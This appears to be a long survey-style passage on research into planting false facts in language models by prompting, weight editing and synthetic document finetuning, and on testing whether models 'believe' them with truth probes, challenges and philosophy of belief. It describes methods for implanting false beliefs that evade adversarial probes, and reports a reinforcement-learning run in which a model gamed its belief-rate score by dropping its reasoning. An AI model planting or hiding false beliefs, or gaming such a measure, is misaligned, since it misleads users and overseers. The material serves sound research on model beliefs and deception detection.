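| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 | Nothing |
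| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 | Reports of a single event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and seals its own cracks | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

An invented *Lindqvist* ruling dated last month would belong in the first class. A claim that Castel imposed no penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* would belong in the second, at least for a model whose training text covers the case.

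For each fact, the researchers prepared a multi-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. In the Kansas description, the amendment passed 52 to 48 because of high turnout in rural counties, and a six-week abortion ban took effect. In reality, voters rejected the amendment. This detail settles questions that a one-line claim leaves open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year.

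The simplest way to plant a fact was prompting. Anthropic's Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second way was to edit the weights directly with a method called AlphaEdit, which treats one layer of the model as a store that links a subject to an answer. If k stands for the activations for the subject ("the temperature for baking a cake") and v for those that lead to the new answer (450°F instead of 350°F), the method looks for a change Δ to the layer's weights W such that

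(W + Δ)k ≈ v and ΔK₀ ≈ 0

where K₀ contains activations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition keeps the edit from disturbing other knowledge. Each edit covers one short statement, so the researchers had to break every description into many separate claims.

The third way was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training on generated documents that all assume the chosen fact. The recipe has four steps:

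1. A language model lists kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and thinks of specific documents of each kind.
2. It writes about 40,000 documents that treat the fact as true, averaging 500 tokens each, and revises each one.
3. The researchers put a short marker in front of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these additions, the trained model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
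4. They train the assistant to predict the text, as in pre-training, but leave the marker out of the scoring.

The variety of the documents mattered. When the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions about indirect consequences. Direct questions alone would not have shown that the model had learned to state the fact but do little else with it.

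### Use, challenge and activations

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, meaning how far a planted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge in use, under challenge and in the activations.

The researchers tested in three ways whether the model used a planted fact. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, they gave the model a task for which the temperature mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about a consequence without mentioning the fact, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs, and asked for a rough estimate that depended on the fact, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. If the planted fact were that *Lindqvist* had paused a filing deadline because an airline was bankrupt, the equivalents might be a memo for a passenger who had missed the deadline, advice to an insolvent airline, and an estimate of how many late claims such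 airlines face. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the planted version or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

They also challenged the planted fact in three ways. In the first, the system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, the model had to find what was wrong with a text that asserted the fact. In the third, another model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

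To test the activations, they first used a standard truth probe trained on unrelated statements. They counted a planting as successful only if the probe classified the planted statement as true and the original one as false. They then trained an adversarial probe to find any single direction that exposes the planted facts. They used SDF to plant 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller Llama model, and added 20 topics with nothing planted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Because some of the planted facts were true, the probe could not succeed merely by detecting which statements came from generated documents.

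Weight editing did poorly almost throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others. The other two methods compare as follows:

| Test | Fact in the prompt | Fact planted by SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, consequences and estimates | The model usually uses the fact | The model usually uses the fact |
| Warning about false training | Agreement falls substantially | Agreement falls slightly |
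| Finding the error in a text | The model often finds it | The model usually misses it, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | The model often gives up the fact | The model usually keeps it |
| Standard truth probe | Reads as true, except for the most egregious facts | Reads as true, except for the most egregious facts |
| Adversarial truth probe | Detects the false facts | Misses all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff ones |

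Neither the tests of use nor the standard truth probe distinguished a fact in the prompt from one in the weights, but the challenges did. After the warning about false training, the model with the Kansas story in its prompt answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the model trained on the story repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48.

A model might also stick to a planted fact because it is playing along. To check this, the researchers took a copy that had not been trained on the facts and told it to pretend they were true. It answered ordinary questions much like the SDF models, but gave up the facts more readily when told to examine its reasoning. The researchers also devised situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. In these, the pretending model gave far fewer answers consistent with the falsehood than the SDF models did for subtle and before-cutoff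 facts. A similar test for *Lindqvist* would ask the model to advise a client who will lose a claim if the case does not exist.

Egregiously false facts were the least stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Either test alone would have been misleading. Success also depended on how likely the original model was to give the false option in a two-option question. That probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures.

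More reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six of the facts, none from after the cutoff, in a Qwen model that reasons step by step, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It changed its position in at most about 10 per cent of its reasoning. The beliefs may have been firm, or the model's training may never have taught it to question its own beliefs.

A search result had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed page with the true version, the SDF models often abandoned the planted fact. But for most classes, an untrained model moved about as far towards the falsehood when the page supported the false version, even though the model had the correct information in its weights. So if a model stops calling *Zicherman* real after reading a page that denies it, that is poor evidence that its belief was shallow.

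Probe readings for related statements suggest that planted facts spread less than the main experiments of Slocum and colleagues indicate. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a test with two Llama models. In the one with 8 billion weights, SDF raised the probe's reading for false baking instructions by 0.38 but left the average for 20 related statements almost unchanged (−0.02). When the planted claim was that the results of arithmetic depend on location, the reading for the claim rose by 0.54 and the average for related statements by 0.16. The test used few statements and much smaller models than Slocum and colleagues did, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

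### Facts dated after the cutoff

Planted facts dated after the model's training cutoff are the closest match to a recent court case, but their scores are the hardest to interpret because the original model agreed with many of them before they were planted. Slocum and colleagues took surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government, and planted versions in which those events did not happen. A model with no information about the fall will tend to assume that the government is still in power, so its answers will fit the planted version even if nothing was planted.

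An appeal would raise the same problem. Appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review, so a model with no information about a new appeal may well guess that the court upheld the decision. If that was also the planted outcome, the guess would count as belief.

Refusals further complicate the scores. On open questions about these events, the original model declined to answer about 50 per cent of the time because the event came after its cutoff, while the SDF models declined about 20 per cent of the time. The researchers scored only the answers that the models gave. If each model received 100 questions and 80 per cent of its answers agreed with the planted fact, both would score 80 per cent, but the SDF model would have agreed 64 times and the original model 40 times. Planting the fact made the models more willing to answer, and these scores don't measure that effect.

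Researchers could control for plausibility by training two copies of a model on opposite versions of a case. One copy would be trained on documents in which the court upheld the *Lindqvist* decision, and the other on documents in which the court reversed it. If each copy then gave the version in its own documents, plausibility could not explain both results. Researchers could also ask for details that a model is unlikely to guess, such as the name of the judge.

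A probe's reading can also be high before a claim is planted. In the test with the smaller Llama models, one planted claim was that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. In the 8-billion-weight model, the probe already gave this claim 0.85 before any planting, and training raised the reading by only 0.09, to 0.94. Someone who saw only the final reading would greatly overestimate the documents' effect.

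A probe can expose a false statement if the model represents it as conflicting with other knowledge. The weights hold nothing that conflicts with the after-cutoff facts, which helps explain why the adversarial probe detected none of them. A true ruling planted in the same way should give much the same probe result.

### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge. They generated about 10,000 false facts in the same four classes, with up to 500 documents for each. Each document followed a system prompt that stated its fact between two tags. They scored only the model's predictions of the document, so the model learned to write as if the tagged fact were true. They also added ordinary questions with no fact or an irrelevant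 one, so that the model would otherwise behave as before.

They then tested the model on facts it had not been trained on. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source in the answer or the visible reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

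These figures come from facts that the same generator wrote. On facts from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and rose to about 0.6 after 4,000. The results also depended heavily on the rule against naming the prompt. A larger Qwen model with 27 billion weights acted on the facts about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of the time without mentioning the prompt.

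Facts dated after the cutoff again behaved differently. They were easy to plant with SDF because nothing in the weights contradicted them. In this experiment they scored lower than with SDF on every test of use, because the model tended to name the prompt as its source, which was accurate, since it had no other source for an event in 2026. The low belief rate therefore shows that the model kept track of where the fact came from, not that it doubted the fact.

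The original and trained models responded very differently to challenges. In one test, the model first stated what it knew about the claim, and the user then objected twice, the second time citing authoritative references. The original model asserted the false fact throughout in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 per cent. Models with a fact planted by SDF kept asserting it even more often. Models were still least likely to keep asserting egregious and after-cutoff facts.

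### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, to stop the model from mentioning the prompt. They rewarded a response only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt or the tags. This raised the share of conversations in which the model kept to the fact when challenged from 47 to 55 per cent, and on some tests brought its belief rate to the same level as SDF's.

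The researchers warn that the higher rate may not reflect deeper belief. The reward was almost the same as their main measure, so the model could have learned not to mention the prompt without accepting the facts any more than before. Their use of different questions for training and testing does not rule this out, because a habit of not mentioning the prompt would carry over to new questions.

In one of their failed attempts, which used a higher learning rate, the model stopped writing almost any reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0. An evaluator who saw only that score would have called the result perfect, even though the score had drifted from what it was supposed to measure. The same could happen with court cases if a developer rewarded a model for describing them without mentioning its search results. Fewer answers would cite web pages, but the answers might depend on those pages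 as much as before.

### Looking for "false" in the activations

Because the reward had made the model's responses less trustworthy as evidence, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens. This tool translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they would favour in the model's output. The last layer of a model already has such a translation, which turns activations into a score for every possible next token. Earlier layers arrange information differently, so the lens first converts their activations into the form used at the last layer:

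scores = U · norm(J·h)

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, norm is the model's own rescaling step, and U is the table that turns the result into token scores. J approximates a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the last layer changes when a number in the chosen layer changes slightly. The researchers fitted a separate J for each layer, using 24 short general texts.

At each position, they looked at the ten tokens with the highest scores and counted those on a list of words connected with falsehood, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The list had 15 English and 35 Chinese words, because the activations of Qwen models often translate into Chinese. They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28. A reading of 0.5 would mean one such word for every two sets of activations. These are the readings taken just after the model had read a fact between the tags:

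| Model | Fact between the tags | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF | The false fact planted in that model | 0.006 |
| SDF | False facts planted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

The original model's activations marked false facts as false, but the activations of the model trained to accept tagged facts barely differed between false and true facts. This is evidence that the trained model was not repeating the facts while internally representing them as false.

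This evidence is limited, though, because the training also weakened the signal elsewhere. When the researchers put ordinary false statements in the system prompt without tags, the reading was 1.74 in the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. They got similar results with a new lens fitted to each trained model, so an outdated lens probably doesn't explain the drop. The training may instead have made the models less likely to represent any statement in a system prompt as false.

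The readings also did not always predict behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, a fact's reading had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the model stuck to that fact when challenged. Afterwards the correlation was −0.37, meaning the model gave up facts with higher readings more often.

A low reading for a recent court case would be especially ambiguous, because the lens counts signs of rejection and a model with no information about *Lindqvist* has no reason to reject it. The reading could be close to zero whether the model believes the case is real or has no belief about it.

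### What planting does to other judgements

Planting a false fact can make a model more willing to accept other inventions. Sutradhar and Roger checked this with the test that compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" after a name. These are the average scores for real names and for matched invented ones:

| Model | Real names | Invented names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
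| SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

SDF raised the average score for invented names from 0.008 to 0.343, even though none of the names tested were related to the planted facts. Scores for famous fictional names rose much less, from 0.002 to 0.063. If a researcher plants *Lindqvist* by SDF and its score rises by 0.3, the whole increase could therefore come from the model accepting unfamiliar names more readily in general. The matched control, such as *Okafor v. Baltic Union Airlines*, must be scored on the same trained model, because a score from before the training would not show this general effect.

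Truth probes show a related kind of damage. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the average readings for plainly true and plainly false statements were initially 0.88 apart. After SDF with one of three egregious facts, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, mainly because the readings for true statements had fallen. Training on travel bookings or helpful conversations left the gap almost unchanged. But training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false training data is not the only possible cause, and a sudden change of subject may have a similar effect.

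### Whether planted facts resemble ordinary ones

These experiments are useful for studying ordinary beliefs only if planted facts behave enough like facts learned in pre-training. That is open to doubt because the training concentrates on a single subject, as in the experiments on negation neglect, and takes place after the model has become an assistant.

This concentration leaves traces in the trained model. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF models mentioned the planted subject more often than the original model did, even in distantly related conversations. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the planted fact. The generated documents had used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. In a small Qwen model trained without the usual precautions, information about the planted fact appeared in the activations for unrelated web text.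 The marker and the added web pages reduced how often models brought up the fact, but they still did so more often than the original model.

Such traces can also mislead a probe. The researchers found that their adversarial probe relied on features connected with false statements, but also on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal or unsurprising something is. The probe may therefore have detected some planted facts by the style of the documents rather than by any sign that the model disbelieved them. Planting true facts alongside the false ones partly controls for this. When the researchers left the true facts out, the probe detected more of the before-cutoff falsehoods, presumably because it could then also use signs of synthetic training.

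*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that researchers know which fact they tried to plant, but need the same methods as for any other belief to find out whether the model believes it. The model may be playing a role, or may believe the fact only in some contexts. On this view, whether a belief stays the same across contexts probably depends more on its content than on how it got into the model.

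The objection is right that planting a fact does not establish whether the model believes it. But researchers still know what they added and where, which is enough to find faults in a test. The standard truth probe gave similar results for facts in the prompt and facts in the weights, so it cannot be used to tell the two apart, whether or not planted facts resemble ordinary ones. A test that does separate them has been shown to work only on planted facts, and might still fail on knowledge from pre-training.

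In these experiments, models usually began to learn a planted fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. An obscure district court ruling may appear in only a handful of documents in a model's training text. A model trained on 40,000 documents about *Lindqvist* is therefore a better stand-in for a model's knowledge of a famous case than of an obscure one.

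## What to conclude when the tests disagree

A researcher who runs several of these tests on *Zicherman* may find that the model's answer is that the case is real, a truth probe gives a low score, and the model's legal memo never relies on the case. Early researchers found a simpler version of this problem. Truth probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which some took to mean that the models were lying.

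### When a probe beats the answer

In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues tested that interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two very old base models. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to the right answer with the probability from a linear probe on its last layer. They sorted the disagreements into three classes.

In confabulation, the model's answer is confidently wrong and the probe's output is uncertain. For the invented case *Lindqvist*, the model might give "real" a probability of 0.9 while the probe gives it 0.5. In "deception", a term the researchers keep in quotation marks, the model's answer is just as confidently wrong, but the probe's output is confidently right, so it might give "real" a probability of 0.05. In heterogeneity, the model's answers are more accurate on some questions and the probe is more accurate on others. For example,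 the answers might be more reliable for landmark decisions and the probe for obscure ones.

These are the accuracies for GPT-J, in per cent. The last column comes from a weighted average of the two probabilities:

| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions from web searches | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science exam questions | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| True and false claims | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

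Confident contradictions were rare on the first two sets. They were common only for the true and false claims, where GPT-J's answers were no better than chance and the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per set and thought a better one might well have changed that result.

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. If a well-calibrated source gives each of 100 answers a probability of 0.7, about 70 of them are right. The probes came close to this on all three sets, but GPT-J's answers did so only on the science questions. The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three sets.

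Combining the probe with the model's answers did better than the probe alone in four of six tests, so the answers contained some information that the linear probe missed. A probe's higher average score is therefore not evidence that a model knows the truth and conceals it. The study can't rule out concealment by a modern assistant, because neither model had been trained as an assistant. Liu and colleagues point out that even a confident contradiction between the probe and the answer would not show concealment, since a model could produce one without choosing to say something it disbelieves.

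### Two current years in one model

Uncertainty explains many of those disagreements, but not what happens when someone tells a model what year it is. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's current year in two ways. They asked for the stated year directly, in ten wordings. To find the implied year, they had the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there", and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms.

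In 13 base models, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which dates a model by the versions of Wikipedia text it predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the phrase reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although one model was then off by five years.

The researchers then trained a small OLMo assistant with a system prompt that gave the current year, and tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 in that prompt. The stated year matched the prompt for 94.6 per cent of the 351 years, and the implied year matched it for 1.7 per cent. (A second table in the study gives these rates as 94.0 and 2.0 per cent.) The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030. In an assistant without this training, the rates were 50.7 and 1.4 per cent.

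Other ways of changing the year also tended to move one measure without the other. These are results for versions of the same OLMo model with two of the target years:

| Method | Target 1988: stated | Target 1988: implied | Target 2041: stated | Target 2041: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Assistant training with all years shifted | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
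| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

This split is unusually clear because the researchers knew where the model got the year 2041 and measured both the date it gave and its grammar. Someone who only asked for the date would conclude that the model had accepted 2041, but it still used grammar that placed 2030 in the future. Gemini's reasoning about its 2026 search results suggested a similar split, but those transcripts contained no separate measure of the year.

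Not every model shows this split. In three Qwen3.5 models, a system prompt moved the stated year every time. It moved the implied year for 0.6 and 1.1 per cent of the targets in two of them, and for 53.3 per cent in the largest, which has 27 billion weights. In one small Gemma model, the implied year followed the prompt more often than the stated year did (39.9 against 23.1 per cent).

A researcher could try a similar test with a court ruling. The prompt would state that an appeals court had overturned the ruling. The model would then answer a question about the ruling's status and, separately, continue a sentence that begins with the ruling's name. Lawyers often write that a valid precedent "holds" something, so if the model reported the reversal but was still more likely to write "holds" than "held", the two results would disagree in the same way. Legal writers do not use the tenses consistently,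 so the researcher would also need to test rulings known to be valid and rulings known to be overturned as controls.

### One hidden belief, several partial ones, or none

Some apparent splits need no special explanation. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts the probability of an event at 60 per cent but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. In their analysis, the chance of choosing an action depends on the degree of belief z through

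log-odds of the action = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b can differ from one task to the next. Suppose z is 0.6 for *Zicherman*, which is log-odds of about 0.41. A task with a = 0 and b = 2 gives a "yes" 69 per cent of the time. With a = −1, the figure is 45 per cent. The model would then usually confirm that the case is real but leave it out of a brief more often than not, with the same degree of belief behind both.

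That explanation fails for the year. The stated year followed the prompt across three and a half centuries while the implied year barely moved, so a single number could not have produced both. Smolin and Wilder found that allowing a second number did not noticeably improve their predictions, so such disagreements may be uncommon among explicit judgements. But none of their prompts tested anything as indirect as verb tense.

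One interpretation of a real disagreement between the tests is that the model has a single belief and its output hides it. On this view, the OLMo model takes the year to be about 2023 and says 2041 to comply with the prompt. The best argument for this interpretation is that internal signs can stay accurate when answers do not. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, misleading earlier questions lowered the accuracy of a model's answers but not that of their probe. Changing activations along a direction found by a probe can also change behaviour, which is one of the four criteria for a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the conditions of several philosophical theories of inner representation, though they find the evidence about dispositions to act less decisive.

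However, a hidden belief about the year should also show up in other tasks, and van Adrichem and colleagues tested two. In the first, models continued phrases about dated events, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", and mostly used the past tense, even for events after the cutoff. In the second, models were asked for the latest host, winner or office-holder in 18 recurring events and posts. The base models gave an answer that was right at the cutoff for 4 per cent of the prompts and an outdated one for 81 per cent. Poor recall of the events may explain some of this, but the results are still hard to reconcile with a settled belief about the date that only the direct answer conceals.

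Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for reading beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. If they are right, researchers should not trust a probe reading over the model's answer just because the reading comes from inside the model.

On another reading, the model has several partial beliefs, and different tasks call up different ones. The best evidence is that each weight edit could move one year while leaving the other almost unchanged. The two measures also depend on different processes. The researchers found a single direction in a larger OLMo model's activations that controls the choice of tense, but no consistent mechanism for the stated year across wordings. Similarly, people in January can know what year it is and still write the old one on a form. This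 reading also fits the double-answer state, in which a model confirms both the old and the new version of a fact.

Partial beliefs can look firm in a single test. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) examined 995 questions that a model had answered correctly every time. For one such fact, accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent when the context contained misleading material. Answers held up better when the model also answered related questions correctly, such as what the fact implies. For *Zicherman*, these questions could cover the parties, the court and the consequences of the ruling.

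The remaining interpretation is that the model has no belief to find. The tense results can support this, because the OLMo models' choices closely matched simple counts of how often "In [year] there" precedes each verb form in their training text. The implied year might be just a habit of wording. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, offer a broader argument. They looked for conversations that would make models give up basic commitments in science, mathematics, history, geography and biology. Across the models they tested, they found conversations in which the model reversed or suspended such a commitment, whereas people usually resist attacks on beliefs that their picture of the world rests on. But a search for the most damaging conversation shows only that one exists, and gives little evidence of how often ordinary users would come across it.

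*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds that neither of two general strategies for denying that language models have minds is conclusive. It defends attributing beliefs to them under certain conditions, as long as "belief" doesn't imply anything as demanding as consciousness. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) is more cautious about degrees of belief, concluding that it is somewhat plausible that models have them but that the evidence is inconclusive.

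### Libraries and librarians

The most developed alternative to attributing beliefs to a language model is to treat it as a tool for passing on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* A library can hold both the fake *Varghese* opinion and the articles that expose it without believing either, and which text a reader gets depends on the request. On this view, we should expect different tests to give different results.

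Lederman and Mahowald argue, on behalf of bibliotechnism, that language models can be like libraries even though libraries do not write new sentences. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because a causal chain connects it to something a person wrote, even if the machine made the copy by accident. A program that replaced the name in a sentence about Shakespeare's birth could print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence would be new and false, but it would still take its meaning from the original words and their arrangement. Language models preserve much more of what makes text intelligible, so their new sentences can borrow meaning in the same way. An invented court opinion can therefore be meaningful even if no person or model believed it.

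New names for particular things are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the reaction that followed the Reign of Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably no one had ever used it for him. In a purer version of the task, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts. No earlier text could link the names to those parts, because the parts did not exist before the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this and ask what would follow.

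A defender of the library view has to find people whose intentions give the new name its reference. They could be the people who rate replies during assistant training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a base model, which has had no such training, could do the task too. They could also be the developers. A precise thermometer can show a temperature nobody has thought of, because its makers meant its numbers to be temperatures. But if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything.

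The user may intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a randomly generated prompt could contain the same request, and the name in the reply would still seem to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising explanation appeals to the reader, who can work out whom the text describes. However, a reader can also make sense of words that the wind happens to form in sand, and those words mean nothing. A defender could also deny that the new names refer at all, but would then have to call apparently meaningful text meaningless.

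The simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a philosophical theory of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour simply and accurately across a wide range of possible situations. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore become more confident that language models have beliefs.

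The argument is reasonable, but consistent use of a new name is weak evidence by itself. ChatGPT also kept using the name *Varghese*, probably by copying it from earlier messages. It would be stronger evidence if a model answered new questions about Marion Starlight with facts about Robespierre that had not come up in the conversation. Even this would show only that the model has some beliefs, and it might still have none about *Zicherman*.

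Whether a name refers to something is also a separate question from whether a model believes anything about that thing. In a later exchange, Steffen Koch argued from the causal theory of reference that names in a model's output refer to what they normally refer to. Green objects in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that this strategy is needlessly controversial. If Koch is right, "Zicherman" in a chatbot's answer refers to the 1996 decision, but this doesn't show that the chatbot believes anything about the decision, since the name on a photocopy also refers to it and a photocopy has no beliefs.

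### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to tend to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever brain mechanism produces those tendencies. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he holds that belief is likewise a pattern of dispositions. He counts conscious experiences as part of the pattern, so he uses "belief*" for the pattern without them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls accounts of belief that leave out conscious experience narrow dispositionalism and those that include it wide dispositionalism.

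Schwitzgebel gives five rough conditions for a language model to have a belief*. Applied to the existence of *Zicherman*, they would require that the model:

1. consistently says that the case is real when asked directly
2. often brings it up, or says things consistent with it, when it bears on another question
3. rarely denies that the case exists, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows
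4. combines it with other things it believes* to reach conclusions that matter to its answer
5. keeps to this pattern unless it receives new evidence.

A model may meet some of these conditions and not others, and Schwitzgebel treats these as in-between cases. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought the models of that time mostly failed the conditions, but came close enough for common knowledge such as the capital of France.

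On this account, we don't have to decide which test reveals the "real" belief. An OLMo model that says the year is 2041 but writes about 2030 as the future has part of the pattern that goes with believing it is 2041, and part of the pattern that goes with believing it is the early 2020s. Calling a belief "partial" explains little unless we specify which part the model has. Schwitzgebel recommends attributing a belief* whenever that is good enough for the purpose at hand. For a lawyer, the important disposition is whether the model would put the case in a brief.

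Schwitzgebel's account also needs less than the functional sense of belief used so far, which requires a stored state. For him, it doesn't matter what is stored or where, as long as the pattern is robust. A truth probe's reading is then useful only to the extent that it predicts what the model will say and do. The disagreement matters most when a web page supplies the fact, because the model may then meet all five conditions only while the page is in its context.

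### Whose belief the tests measure

The tests may disagree about the year partly because the year a model implies and the year it states are being treated as the same thing. The base models already had an implied year, but the stated year became stable only with assistant training. A small OLMo base model gave years with a standard deviation of 15 across the ten wordings, while the assistant made from it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers removed all examples with numbers of 1000 or more from the assistant training, the model still gave one consistent year, 2021. Learning to follow instructions had made the answer consistent, and the years in the training examples helped determine which year the model gave.

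"Does the model believe that *Varghese* is real?" is similarly ambiguous. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model in the strict sense does nothing until it is part of a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks it becomes more appropriate to speak of belief as these systems become more sophisticated. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and that it has "quasi-beliefs". Each candidate calls for a different test:

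| Whose belief | Relevant test | What is known or likely about *Varghese* |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Continuations of plain text, compared with matched invented names | Probably no belief in early 2023 |
| Assistant | Reworded questions and practical tasks in new conversations, with search off | No settled view, judging by Willison's varying summaries |
| One conversation | Questions and probe readings after the earlier messages | In Schwartz's conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly treated the case as real |
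| System with search | Repeated questions with search on, and a log of the pages it fetched | A current system should call the case fake if it finds the news reports |

All the rows can be correct at once. If Chalmers is right about conversations, Schwartz may have been talking to something with a quasi-belief that *Varghese* was real, even though the weights didn't support it. A closed-book test in a new conversation would not detect that quasi-belief, and a probe reading from Schwartz's conversation would be weak evidence about the assistant in general.

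The natural test for a system with search is whether its confidence responds properly to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) ran this test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in *From Evidence to Belief* by adding passages to the prompt. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.925 without a passage and 0.986 with a supporting one. It fell to 0.875 with a passage that contradicted the right answer and to 0.861 with an irrelevant one, which should have made no difference. These figures measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, so they do not track confidence in a single claim. A test with *Zicherman* should ask each time for the probability that the case is real.

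It is also unclear what counts as part of such a system. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss whether the characters that language models simulate can have beliefs. They describe the philosopher Jonathan Birch's objection that several models may help produce one character in a single conversation, leaving no single thing to hold the beliefs. Chat products with search raise the same problem, since the reply depends on a router, a search index and at least one model. When ChatGPT's answer about the capture of Maduro changed, a belief attributed to the whole system would have changed too, but a belief attributed to the model probably would not have.
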